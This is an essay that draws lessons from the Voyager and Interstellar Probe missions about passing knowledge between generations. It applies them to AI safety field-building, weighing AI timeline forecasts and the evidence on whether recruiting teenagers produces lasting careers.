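The Voyager engineers' most ambitious repair came in 2026. Each probe loses about four watts of power a year. Voyager 1's tape recorder broke decades ago, but engineers left it switched on because its warmth kept nearby fuel lines from freezing. The designers had included a heater that used less power but gave off less heat, and engineers calculated that switching to it might leave a thruster too cold to work. Engineer David Woerner suggested making many such changes at once, so that the heat lost and gained would balance.

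The team spent nine months on the analysis and then tried the plan on Voyager 2, the healthier probe. In May they ran the new arrangement for 40 minutes to see whether equipment that had never been switched on would work. In June they ran it for six hours to check the temperatures, and in July they made it permanent. It saved about ten watts, which should give the probe roughly two more years.

Nshan Kazaryan, the engineer who communicates with the Voyager probes, is 25. His colleague Linda Spilker joined the mission before launch, in her first job after college, and plans to stay until both spacecraft stop transmitting. Voyager therefore has the overlap between generations that succession planners want, on a budget of $5 million a year, but this came about largely through personal loyalty. Both Dodd and Spilker had left for other work and happened to come back.

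It would be easy to overgeneralize from Voyager. It had robust hardware and two spacecraft, so one could fail without ending the mission. When a probe fails after three years, no one learns whether its team could have passed on their knowledge. New Horizons, which flew past Pluto, will be another test. Its team thinks it could operate until 2050, according to Supercluster.

### A team designed to last fifty years

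The proposed Interstellar Probe would study the space beyond the Sun's influence for at least 50 years. Vertesi, who advised its designers, told Eos that the problem with their plan was that "by then they'll all be dead". One designer, Kathleen Mandt, expected to be about 100 by then.

Fountain, Krimigis and Vertesi (2021), in *Challenges and strategies for supporting a very-long-duration mission*, looked for lessons in Voyager, New Horizons and Cassini, which orbited Saturn for 13 years. They organised the lessons around tacit knowledge, repair work and continuity of management.

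In Vertesi's example of tacit knowledge, somebody fixed a fault 25 years ago and happened to mention the fix to a trainee over lunch. When the fault happens again, the former trainee knows what to do. No archivist would have known to record the fix, because nobody can tell in advance which details will matter. In her experience, people pass on this kind of knowledge when they solve a problem together, and a mentor who only meets a junior for coffee passes on much less.

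Repair is the skill of keeping an ageing system useful beyond its original plan. Voyager's engineers need to know what each part was for and what else it does by accident. For example, a broken tape recorder was warming a pipe, and a successor who knew only the official instructions would have switched the recorder off.

Continuity of management is the hardest of the three for scientists to accept. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads an instrument, usually keeps the job for as long as the mission lasts. McNutt and colleagues think this can't work if the mission must outlive its leaders. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that an organisation built around one person's charisma fades with that person unless it becomes a bureaucracy, with defined posts that other people can fill. Vertesi, a member of the team, admits that scientists hate bureaucracy, but the team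 would run the mission more like a navy, where the captain's job stays the same when a ship gets a new captain.

The main proposal is to change leaders every ten years, so that the team has practised handing over several times before the probe reaches its destination.

| Years | Leadership | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | First leaders build and launch the instruments | Set up the databases |
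| 11–20 | Deputies take over and the first leaders become "PI Emeritus" | Bring in ten outside scientists and test the records in use |
| 21–30 | The next deputies take over | Apply lessons from the early flight |
| 31–40 | Review of continuity | Bring in more scientists and form teams that use several instruments |
| 41–50 | New leaders for those joint teams | Upgrade systems and bring in another wave of scientists |

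The other recommendations are meant to make this timetable work. Every leader would have a formal deputy, every role would have a junior scientist as apprentice or assistant, and written rules would govern promotion. Contracts would have to allow an instrument's leadership to pass to someone at another institution. Within ten years of construction, each instrument would pass from its inventor to an institution with its own technicians, much as an observatory owns a telescope that many astronomers use. The new leader would need authority over the instrument as well as responsibility for it, since otherwise the handover would be a formality.

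McNutt and colleagues would base the mission at an institution likely to last, and would ask every partner what happens if it can't keep its commitments. They want a permanent librarian to keep the mission's design records findable and usable, and a separate archivist for its scientific data. The team would move files to new formats before the old formats became unreadable. Newcomers would be introduced to the mission's customs as well as its equipment, and older members would record oral histories and write memoirs. At least two working simulators would let new staff practise without endangering the spacecraft. Because government budgets don't stay fixed for 50 years, each phase should produce a success that the team can show to its funders.

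Vertesi also points to rituals, which sound silly but have a practical purpose. The team for Europa Clipper, a probe now on its way to Jupiter, built a large black monolith in honour of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each year, the outgoing leaders of its working groups stand in front of it and hand their successors a big bone while music from the film plays. Everybody laughs, but the ceremony also makes clear who is now in charge. Other rituals can be as simple as letting junior members ask the first questions in a meeting.

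Voyager complicates the case for term limits. Stone, whom Dodd considers the most important person in its history, held the same post for five decades, and a ten-year limit would have removed him before the Uranus flyby. His success doesn't refute the proposal, because a mission can't count on finding someone that good who stays healthy for that long, but it shows that a limit can remove an exceptional person. The historical examples in the Interstellar Probe study are also selected for success. They include the Dutch East India Company, which lasted almost 200 years before going bankrupt.

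Some scientists think a mission should be short enough for the people who worked on it to see it arrive, a view that Centauri Dreams' *Go Voyager* (2017) describes and rejects. Slava Turyshev, who leads a proposal for a different mission to very distant space, warned in Eos against too rigid a structure. Nobody has been able to test the full set of recommendations, because Interstellar Probe is still a concept. Its supporters discussed their next steps in a conference paper, *Interstellar Probe* (2025).

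### Keeping people through the gaps

Planned handovers help only if there are successors. In *Lessons learned from (and since) the Voyager 2 flybys*, Hammel (2020) reflects on a field that has waited more than 30 years for another mission to Uranus or Neptune. She was at primary school when engineers developed Voyager, at high school when it launched, and starting her first research job when it passed Neptune. The scientists who will use data from the next mission are children now, so she wants its leaders to accept that they are building it for other people. She compares these leaders with the builders of York Minster, which took 252 years to build.

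Hammel's account of how planetary scientists stayed in practice is more useful than the cathedral comparison popular in this field, which is slightly misleading because masons could practise on other churches. The scientists observed Uranus and Neptune through telescopes such as Hubble and reanalysed Voyager's old data with better computers, which gave young scientists real work. Hammel also warns that once a mission costs more than about a billion dollars, good science isn't enough to get it funded, and its leaders need political and industrial allies too.

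At a May 2024 workshop on a proposed Uranus mission, only 13% of poll respondents had funding to work on Uranus, which shows how weak the link between generations can be. *The Uranus Flagship* (Simon, Prockter and colleagues, 2025) describes three programmes that introduce younger people to missions. L'Space trains mostly undergraduates, free of charge and with lower grade requirements than usual. Here2Observe pairs a group of undergraduates and their lecturer with a NASA mission so that they can follow its work. Insightseers gives graduate students and recent PhDs a mentor and brings them to the meetings where a mission's scientists make decisions. Participants at that level preferred to attend in person because they also needed to meet people.

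The workshop's organisers wanted "emeritus" membership to become normal so that senior scientists would feel able to make room for successors. Without such a title, someone who has led an instrument for 20 years may have to choose between keeping the job and losing all contact with it. The title can help only if emeritus members give up the right to make decisions.

Shadowing doesn't help a researcher whose contract ends before the next mission starts. In *Cultivating Long-Term Planning, Collaboration, and Mission Continuity in Astrobiology*, Spiers, Weber and colleagues (2025), early-career researchers in the search for life beyond Earth, point out that people leave during gaps between missions and rarely return, since industry has few related research jobs to keep their skills fresh. They want grants for analysing existing data to include money for students and recent PhDs, because most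 of this funding now goes to established scientists. They have no simple solution for the move from temporary to permanent jobs, which is probably where the field loses most of the people it has trained.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI safety

Interstellar Probe's designers know where the spacecraft is going and can specify decades ahead what it should measure. AI safety has no such fixed destination. Its researchers change their minds about which problems matter, and a successor who faithfully carried out a plan from 2019 might be wasting effort. This favors handing down reasons over plans. If a team records that it chose a test because models couldn't yet browse the web, its successors will know when to drop that test. Dodd's complaint about Voyager's documents applies even more to AI safety, because the field's assumptions go out of date so quickly.

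AI safety has no equivalent of NASA either. No institution could employ everyone, own the records and enforce ten-year terms across companies, universities and small nonprofits. The field's largest funder comes closest to a central authority, but relying on one funder is risky, as Non-Trivial found when Good Ventures withdrew from high school programmes. NASA missions share this weakness, and Vertesi calls their dependence on government money a "single point of failure". AI safety organisations could therefore still use McNutt and colleagues' advice to ask partners what happens if one of them drops out. For example, a training programme could arrange for another group to take over its teaching materials and list of mentors if it closes.

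Some skills also stay useful longer than others. Voyager's engineers need to understand computers from the 1970s because nobody can replace the ones on board, and Vertesi notes that her students arrive knowing only modern programming languages. AI companies replace their models every few months, so detailed knowledge of one model's quirks soon loses its value. Other knowledge lasts longer, such as how a promising result turned out to be a mistake, or which questions an AI company tends to avoid answering. Safety teams could teach this lasting knowledge with something like a mission simulator. They could keep an old test, its data and the error later found in it, then ask each new researcher to look for the error before telling them the answer.

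Competing employers are a bigger obstacle. NASA scientists often work together for decades, whereas an AI safety researcher may move from a fellowship to a nonprofit to an AI company in three years. Vertesi thinks such moves make it hard to pass on knowledge within any one organisation, and that non-disclosure agreements stop people from taking what they learned to their next employer. People who change teams can spread good methods, as they did during Apollo, but Apollo's flight teams had the same employer and no reason to keep secrets from each other. Nonprofits can reduce the loss by publishing their methods and failures. Companies will share less, but they could still agree to exchange lessons about safety tests when those lessons don't reveal how to build a better model.

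Finally, transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which would make a plan for leaders in 2056 pointless. Succession would still matter, because people in AI safety already leave their posts every year or two, and the field is growing so fast that most of its members are new. At 50% growth a year, a third of the people in a field joined within the past year and 70% within the past three, even if nobody leaves. Voyager's managers worried about veterans dying, but an AI safety manager is more likely to find that nobody in the office has been there longer than 18 months.

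University groups therefore can't copy the ten-year terms or permanent host institutions, but they can use deputies, overlapping terms and shared work on a shorter timescale. A group with two co-presidents who both serve from September to June loses all its experienced leaders at once. If one of them starts in January instead, each new president works beside someone who has already done the job for several months, at no extra cost. The two presidents should run a course or event together, since Vertesi found that people learn most from shared tasks. The departing president can then stay on as an adviser who answers questions but doesn't vote.

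Overlap between outgoing and incoming paid staff costs money, and it costs more when turnover is frequent. If each research manager stays for two years and spends the last two months working alongside a successor, the employer pays for about 9% more staff time than it would with no overlap. With ten-year terms, the same overlap would add less than 2%. Small nonprofits will be tempted to skip the overlap to save money, and grantmakers could remove that temptation by funding handovers as a separate budget line.

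## Is there time for a generational effort?

A 15-year-old who first hears about AI safety this winter might finish a degree and start full-time work at 22, near the end of 2033. If transformative AI arrives before then, she will probably be too late to influence how people build it. This is the strongest objection to recruiting teenagers, and a weaker version applies to anyone who needs years of training. How strong the objection is depends partly on how likely transformative AI is to arrive early, and partly on what the field would otherwise do with the money and attention.

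### When an hour of work is worth most

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, changes over time. He found one general reason to delay such work and four to do it soon.

The reason for delay is that people see distant threats poorly, so they easily pick the wrong problem. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn that another risk was more serious, that laws mattered more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

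Other work is more useful when people do it early. Course setting, or working out whether a movement is heading the right way, saves more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growing a movement is also more useful early, because recruits can bring in recruits of their own. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, until the movement had reached everyone who was easy to interest. He was least sure about serial depth, his term for work whose stages have to happen in sequence. Deep research may have many such stages, but the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

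Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on strategy, training and growth, and leave most specialised research for later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left about 25 to 35 years.

On this schedule, recruiting teenagers in 2014 made very good sense. A 15-year-old from that year is now 27 and could be running a research team. But the decade Ord set aside for growth is over, and nearsightedness has become a smaller problem because researchers can now test real models for deception instead of guessing what advanced AI will look like. An hour of recruiting probably also yields less than it did, because thousands of people already apply for places and the field has too few supervisors for them. One reader disagreed when the essay resurfaced on the EA Forum in 2026,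 saying that the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had repeatedly drained people and money from the projects that were making it grow.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks most people who argue about whether timelines are short or long should hold neither view. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, so anyone confident about a narrow range of years has to believe many equally capable people are wrong. The experts themselves are also much less certain than journalists imply by quoting single dates.

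Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In the forecast Ord cites, 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. By presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later, which implies a 37% chance that such AI would arrive after January 2033. Ord's own median is 2038. He gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

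Ord warns politicians not to treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. But Ord also thinks that people in AI safety undervalue projects that need five or more years, such as training promising students. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one in five chance that the book will be too late, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have its effect should still choose it about half the time after allowing for timelines.

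His evidence that slow projects can pay off comes from successes. Giving What We Can, which he helped to launch in 2009, persuaded more than 10,000 people to pledge part of their income to charity. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how large the payoff can be, but they are weak evidence of how often it comes, because plenty of other people started organisations and fields in those years that came to nothing.

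A longer wait also changes what a teenager ought to learn. Ord thinks the leading companies, the technology and the politics may all be different by 2035, so he is less keen on plans that depend on today's details. Statistics, law and knowing how to check an argument would be useful in most of those futures, but a course on the weaknesses of this year's models may be useless before a pupil leaves school.

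### What the delay costs

Ord's reasoning about the book works for recruits too. If *V* is the value of someone's work when it comes in time, and *P* is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived when the work starts, then

expected value = *V* × *P*.

The table shows *P* for three hypothetical people whom the field reached in March 2026, when Ord published his essay. The student is unusually quick and becomes useful within a year. The mid-career recruit needs two years, one to change jobs and one to learn the subject. The 15-year-old needs seven years. Kokotajlo and Ord gave only some points on their curves, so I filled in the rest with straight lines between those points.

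| Recruit | Years until useful work | *P*, Kokotajlo | *P*, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 90% | 97% |
| Mid-career recruit | 2 | 80% | 93% |
| 15-year-old | 7 | 37% | 71% |

To have the same expected value as the student's work, the teenager's would have to be worth 2.4 times as much on Kokotajlo's forecast and 1.4 times as much on Ord's. Differences in cost can easily outweigh these penalties. A place on Leaf's online course costs about $110, while a MATS fellow's stipend and computing alone come to $27,000. Leaf's course is good value if even a small share of its pupils end up in the field, but not if almost none do.

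The formula counts anyone who starts before transformative AI arrives, even someone who starts a month before and won't get much done. Adding up *P* over all the years someone could work gives their expected number of useful years. On Kokotajlo's forecast, counting up to 2051, the student gets about 7.3 years, the mid-career recruit 6.4 and the teenager 3.6. If the mid-career recruit is 46, like Ruth the aircraft-engine manager, she'll probably retire around 2045, but that reduces her total by less than one year, because transformative AI will probably have arrived by then anyway. So on this forecast, being able to work for decades is only a weak reason to recruit young people. It is a stronger reason on Ord's forecast, which leaves a good chance that they will have those decades before transformative AI arrives.

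### Rerunning the example with forecasts from late 2026

Forecasters shortened their AI timelines considerably in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its forecasters, including Kokotajlo, all now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

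An expert panel gave very different answers in April and May. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. If AGI does come, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, with a median year of 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

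The next table repeats the calculation with a start date of December 2026. The student's chance comes directly from the November range. For the other two recruits, I assumed that if such AI hasn't arrived by 2028, later years unfold as Kokotajlo expected in March. I spread the panel's 20% evenly over the years to 2039.

| Recruit | Useful work starts | *P*, November forecast | *P*, expert panel |
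|---|---|---|---|
| Student | End of 2027 | 35–65% | 98% |
| Mid-career recruit | End of 2028 | 31–57% | 97% |
| 15-year-old | End of 2033 | 14–27% | 89% |

The November forecast is bad news for all three. The teenager is still about 2.4 times worse off than the student, largely because of how I filled in the later years. But even the quick student may now be too late, so anyone who believes this forecast has a reason to fund people who already work in the field. The delay hardly matters under the panel's figures.

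These groups were forecasting slightly different things. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as they do. Most of the panel also has to agree that it exists. Ord has in mind AI that is capable of taking over the world and that doubles the pace of science. These different definitions explain some of the gap between the forecasts, though surely not most of it.

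The panel's record is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner than the panel does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most, and experts also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP, which are closer to what "transformative" means than a mathematics proof is.

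There are also good reasons to doubt the November forecast. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that is excellent at everything. That step may require data that can only come from other kinds of work. He also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Some commentators explained the acceleration with the staff's own estimates of how much faster they worked, and Tadepalli had used a figure of seven times himself. He then worked out that, if that figure were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their newest AI rather than an older model, their answers implied a speed-up of about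 1.3 times.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. But he thinks it only moderately more likely than before that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

The forecasters' changes of mind are another reason for caution. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland brought their median dates for expert-level AI forward by about a year and a half in the spring. Their dates barely moved in August. METR then published its report, which described a pace of progress that had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's model. The forecasters may well be right to revise their dates, but a programme for 15-year-olds can't start and stop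 with each revision.

The forecasters also assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made this a rule in August and said that earlier forecasts had been unclear about it. Recruiters, however, have to allow for a slowdown. If there is a 20% chance that governments or companies delay transformative AI until after 2033, the teenager's chance of starting in time rises from 14–27% to 31–42%. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, and if one succeeded, transformative AI would arrive later than they forecast and long projects would be more valuable.

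The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 at a little under half. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case such AI doesn't arrive in 2027. No single programme for teenagers can work that quickly, but a field that also funds people who are useful today can avoid both problems.

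### Fewer people now than later

Even when a recruit arrives in time, their work may be worth less than it would have been earlier. Ord says that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

A rough calculation assumes that the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, so a person who joins a field of 1,000 adds ten times as much as one who joins a field of 10,000. If the field grows by 20% a year, much more slowly than it has been growing, it will be three times as large when the teenager starts as when the student does. The teenager's first year of work is then worth a third as much as the student's, before accounting for timelines. Including timelines lowers this to about 14% under Kokotajlo's March forecast and about 24% under Ord's.

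The calculation comes out badly for the teenager because it assumes that newcomers do the same things as their predecessors. If she learns something the field lacks in 2033, she will face less competition. She may also know better what to work on, as Ord's old point about nearsightedness suggests. If his guess of a tenfold difference still held, it would more than outweigh the effect of crowding. It probably doesn't hold now that the threat is closer and easier to study, but nobody has measured either effect.

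Owen Cotton-Barratt made a broader case for early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Other things being equal, he favors working sooner and preparing for risks that may arrive soon. We don't know when each risk will come, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. Those later workers can't help with a risk that arrives early, so an early arrival can deserve more attention than its probability suggests.

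Suppose there is a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives in two years, when 2,000 people are working on safety, and a 75% chance that it arrives in fifteen years, when there are 20,000. If one more person's contribution is again inversely proportional to the number of workers, the value of that person preparing for the early arrival is 0.25 ÷ 2,000, and the value of preparing for the late one is 0.75 ÷ 20,000. The next worker would therefore contribute more than three times as much by preparing for the early arrival, even though it is only a third as likely.

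Cotton-Barratt was arguing with people who mostly expected AI to take decades, and he thought they were neglecting the chance that it would come soon. Ord agrees that this chance shouldn't be neglected. He thinks governments still prepare too little for an early arrival, but that people in AI safety already hedge heavily against one and may be betting on it. He isn't sure, because he can't see everyone's work. Recent funding for young people fits his impression, since Coefficient Giving backed university students with $50 million while Good Ventures stopped funding programmes for high schools. If most of the field is already working on the assumption that AI will come early, Cotton-Barratt's own reasoning about diminishing returns suggests that the next worker may do more good by preparing for a later arrival.

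### Can recruits become useful faster?

The discussion so far has treated the length of training as fixed, but Kairos thinks it has shrunk. When the organisation started in mid-2024, its staff worried that early-career recruits would take too long to train if AI came soon. They estimated that their best people would take one to three years to have an impact, and considered redirecting much of their work as a result. They now estimate five to nine months, and have become keener on university groups. They attribute the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency.

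Kairos is describing its most promising people, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of the organisers it supports through Pathfinder, though it says it is hard to be precise about whom it means. With well over 500 places in SPAR and more than 100 organisers, that comes to more than 80 people in a round. Kairos has published a general observation that many more of these people now move unusually fast, but no list of start and finish dates. If this were true of students in general, it would answer much of the objection for anyone already at university.

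Choosing the best people afterwards could produce much of the result by itself. If staff are more likely to call someone promising once she has found a job quickly, the promising group will look quick whatever the programme does. Including recent recruits also makes the average look too short. If half of a group will take six months to find useful work and the other half will take thirty, everyone who has a job nine months after the programme will have taken six. The average at that point will be six months, though it will eventually rise to eighteen. Kairos could avoid both problems by picking its promising people on the day they start, then reporting what share of them are in useful jobs after six, twelve and twenty-four months.

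Still, some of the speed-up is probably real. Interest in AI safety has risen sharply, so more people arrive having already read a lot about it, and Kairos has found that short workshops are good at getting these people to switch to full-time work. But the figure of five to nine months leaves out the years before they reached Kairos, when they first became interested.

A faster route into the field could help a few teenagers too. If the 15-year-old joined a mentored research project in her first year at university and found a job at 19, she would need four years instead of seven. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, that would raise her chance of starting in time from 37% to about 62%. Few people could do this, and most of those who tried would be competing with graduates for jobs. For anyone already in the last year of school, though, the wait may be closer to Kairos's old estimate than to seven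 years.

### What would be left to do afterwards?

The formula gives no value to work that begins after transformative AI arrives. Ord's claim is milder, that plans which mature afterwards are "likely to be significantly disrupted". If such work keeps a share *w* of its value, the formula becomes

expected value = *V* × [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *w*].

If *w* is a quarter, the teenager in the March example keeps 53% of her full value under Kokotajlo's forecast instead of 37%, and 36% to 45% under the November forecast instead of 14% to 27%. The value of *w* therefore matters about as much as the date.

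For technical research, *w* may be close to zero. Lifland and colleagues define an AI that is superhuman at research roughly as one that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose. A company with such an AI would have little reason to hire a 22-year-old to do the same job, and if people had lost control of the AI, career plans would no longer matter.

Change could also come more slowly than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI having an impact by 2040 comparable to that of electricity, with 24% for something like agriculture and 11% for something on the scale of the rise of humans. Electricity transformed nearly every job, but it took decades and created a lot of work for inspectors, engineers and lawmakers. If AI followed that pattern, people would have to check that AI systems do what their owners claim, decide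 who is liable when they don't, and repair laws that no longer fit. A pause would create similar work, since each side would want inspectors to confirm that the other was keeping to it.

Some roles belong to people for reasons other than skill. The law reserves the offices of judge and member of parliament for people, and an AI that wrote better judgments could become a judge only if people chose to allow it. Young people will live longest with what the current generation decides, and they will have to decide whether to keep those roles for humans. This is a better reason to teach teenagers about AI than the hope that many will become researchers, and it applies to far more of them.

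It also involves much less delay. An American who is 15 now can write to her representative this week and vote in the 2030 midterm elections, three years before she could start work as a graduate. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she founded Encode. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, arguing for stricter audits will have given a teenager some chance to affect it, which preparing for a research career would not.

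## Does early contact lead to lasting careers?

Even if a programme reaches teenagers early enough to influence their careers, those who later work in AI safety might have done so anyway. Funders therefore need to know its counterfactual effect, which is how much it changed what participants went on to do. Researchers can't observe what participants would have done without the programme, so they have to compare them with similar people who didn't take part. Hardly anyone in AI safety has done this, but researchers who study science careers have, although they ask about broader choices, such as whether to take a science degree.

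### Children who expect to become scientists

Education Week's *Education Report Roundup* (2010) describes a study of 116 scientists and graduate students, 65% of whom said their interest in science began before middle school. Women were more likely to credit school activities, while most men remembered things they had done on their own, such as home experiments or reading science fiction. But everyone in the sample had stayed in science, and the study didn't include people in other careers. If 65% of them had also been interested in science as children, early interest wouldn't help predict who becomes a scientist.

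An earlier study, *Planning Early for Careers in Science* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2006), avoided this problem by starting with children. It used a national survey that asked American eighth-graders in 1988 what work they expected to be doing at 30, and looked at 3,359 of them who had graduated from college by 2000. Those who had expected a job in science were about twice as likely as the others to have a degree in the life sciences, and three times as likely to have one in the physical sciences or engineering. According to the University of Virginia (2006), the study controlled for test scores, demographics and the parents' education and jobs. Pupils with average maths results who expected a science career were much more likely to take a physical science or engineering degree than pupils with high results who didn't.

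Early plans predict later degrees, but changing a 13-year-old's plans might not change her degree. Having an aunt who is a chemist, for example, may make a child more likely both to expect to become a scientist and to become one, and no survey can measure every such influence. Tai and his colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't proved an unbroken chain of causes. They also left out everyone without a degree by 2000, and they counted degrees rather than careers. *Factors That Influence Persistence in Science and Engineering Career Aspirations*, Mau's study of the same national data, found that academic ability and confidence in maths were two of the strongest predictors of who kept an early ambition to work in science or engineering. A programme that selects able, confident teenagers therefore selects people who tend to keep such plans anyway.

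### Growing up near inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) came closer to isolating the effect of early contact. The study linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and found that children who grew up in areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves. On its own, this is weak evidence for an effect of early contact, since such areas may also have richer parents and better schools.

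Families that moved make a better comparison. Two families might leave a town with few inventors for the same city with many, one when their child is 5 and the other when their child is 15. The families are probably alike in many ways because they chose the same city, but the younger child will spend ten more years of childhood there. Bell and his colleagues found that children who moved to such places at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. The comparison would be misleading only if families who move early differ from those who move late in some other way that affects inventing.

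Children who grew up around inventors in one technology tended to patent in the same technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women nearby had invented in it, while male inventors made no difference to them. A good school would presumably have helped both sexes in many fields, so role models and personal contacts are a more likely explanation than school quality.

This is encouraging for youth recruitment because it suggests that contact in childhood can steer people towards a specific branch of technology. But these children lived near inventors for years, while a pupil on a five-week online course gets a few hours of discussion. Girls may also get less from meeting AI safety researchers than boys, since most alignment researchers are men. Programmes could partly make up for this by recruiting more women as mentors.

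### A randomised trial of summer programmes

The best evidence comes from a trial of summer programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at an elite technical university in the United States, reported by Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022) in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*. In 2014, 2015 and 2016, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to one of three programmes or to a control group. The sample was 2,084 high-school students, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. About 35% of the students were Black, 43% were Hispanic and 24% were the first in their family to go to college.

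The six-week residential programme made students who enrolled 17 percentage points more likely to attend a competitive college, 8 points more likely to graduate within four years and 13 points more likely to choose a STEM degree, according to Results for America's *STEM summer programs*. Cohodes and colleagues calculated that these improvements in education raised predicted earnings by 3% to 15%, but they didn't measure actual earnings or careers.

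Only the fully residential programmes produced large gains in STEM degrees, although the mostly online one served the same kind of motivated pupil. This matters for AI safety because a place at SPARC's camp costs at least 30 times as much as one on Leaf's online course. The online course could be better value even with a small fraction of the camp's effect, but nobody has yet shown that it has that much.

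There are two reasons to expect less from AI safety camps than from the STEM programmes. First, the STEM programmes succeeded by pushing students to apply to elite universities and go there, Cohodes told Teachers College in *STEM Success in Higher Ed Strengthened with Summer Programs, Study Finds*. A pupil with an olympiad medal, of the kind SPARC recruits, probably meant to apply there already. An AI safety programme for talented pupils who know nobody at a top university would have more room to help.

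The other reason is that the students in the trial were already interested in STEM when they applied, so the programmes helped them act on that interest and didn't have to create it. A camp that introduces pupils to AI safety for the first time has to create the interest, which is harder, and then needs them to choose one small field out of the hundreds open to a STEM graduate.

### What people in the field remember

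In AI safety, funders have mostly asked successful people how they got there. Coefficient Giving ran such a survey in late 2020 of people doing or considering longtermist work. It mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and thought promising, and 217 responded. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, and 9% had heard of them by 16. Asked what age would have been best for them personally to first hear of these ideas, they answered 16 on average.

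The survey is limited as evidence for reaching people at school because, as Rose warns, it mostly captured success stories. Someone who met these ideas at 15, found them off-putting and chose another career would not have been invited to take part. The 9% is also hard to interpret because nobody knows what share of all the people who hear of these ideas first do so by 16. If that share is also about 9%, early contact makes no difference to who ends up in the field, but if it is only 2%, early contact looks very effective.

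The survey also asked people to name the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. They gave 867 answers, and around half had no clear link to effective altruism or related communities. Some people listed a supportive family or an open mind, which funders can't provide.

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60% of the 329 respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding among their four biggest influences. Programmes for school pupils appeared much less often than university groups. Seven people named ESPR and six named the Atlas Fellowship, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The survey came too early to judge Atlas, which had only started in 2022. Some of the mentions may not come from former pupils, because camps influence their teachers too. For example, while teaching at Atlas, Aric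 Floyd, who presents videos about AI, met the colleague who later hired him.

The individual stories in Asya Bergal's essay show how hard it is to assign credit. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, came across rationalist writing and effective altruism at 14 through a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. He went to ESPR at 17 or 18 and spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore safety work even though he wasn't certain about it. In 2020, when Covid had made a master's degree unattractive, he nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but chose to spend a year doing three AI safety internships instead. Anthropic then hired him.

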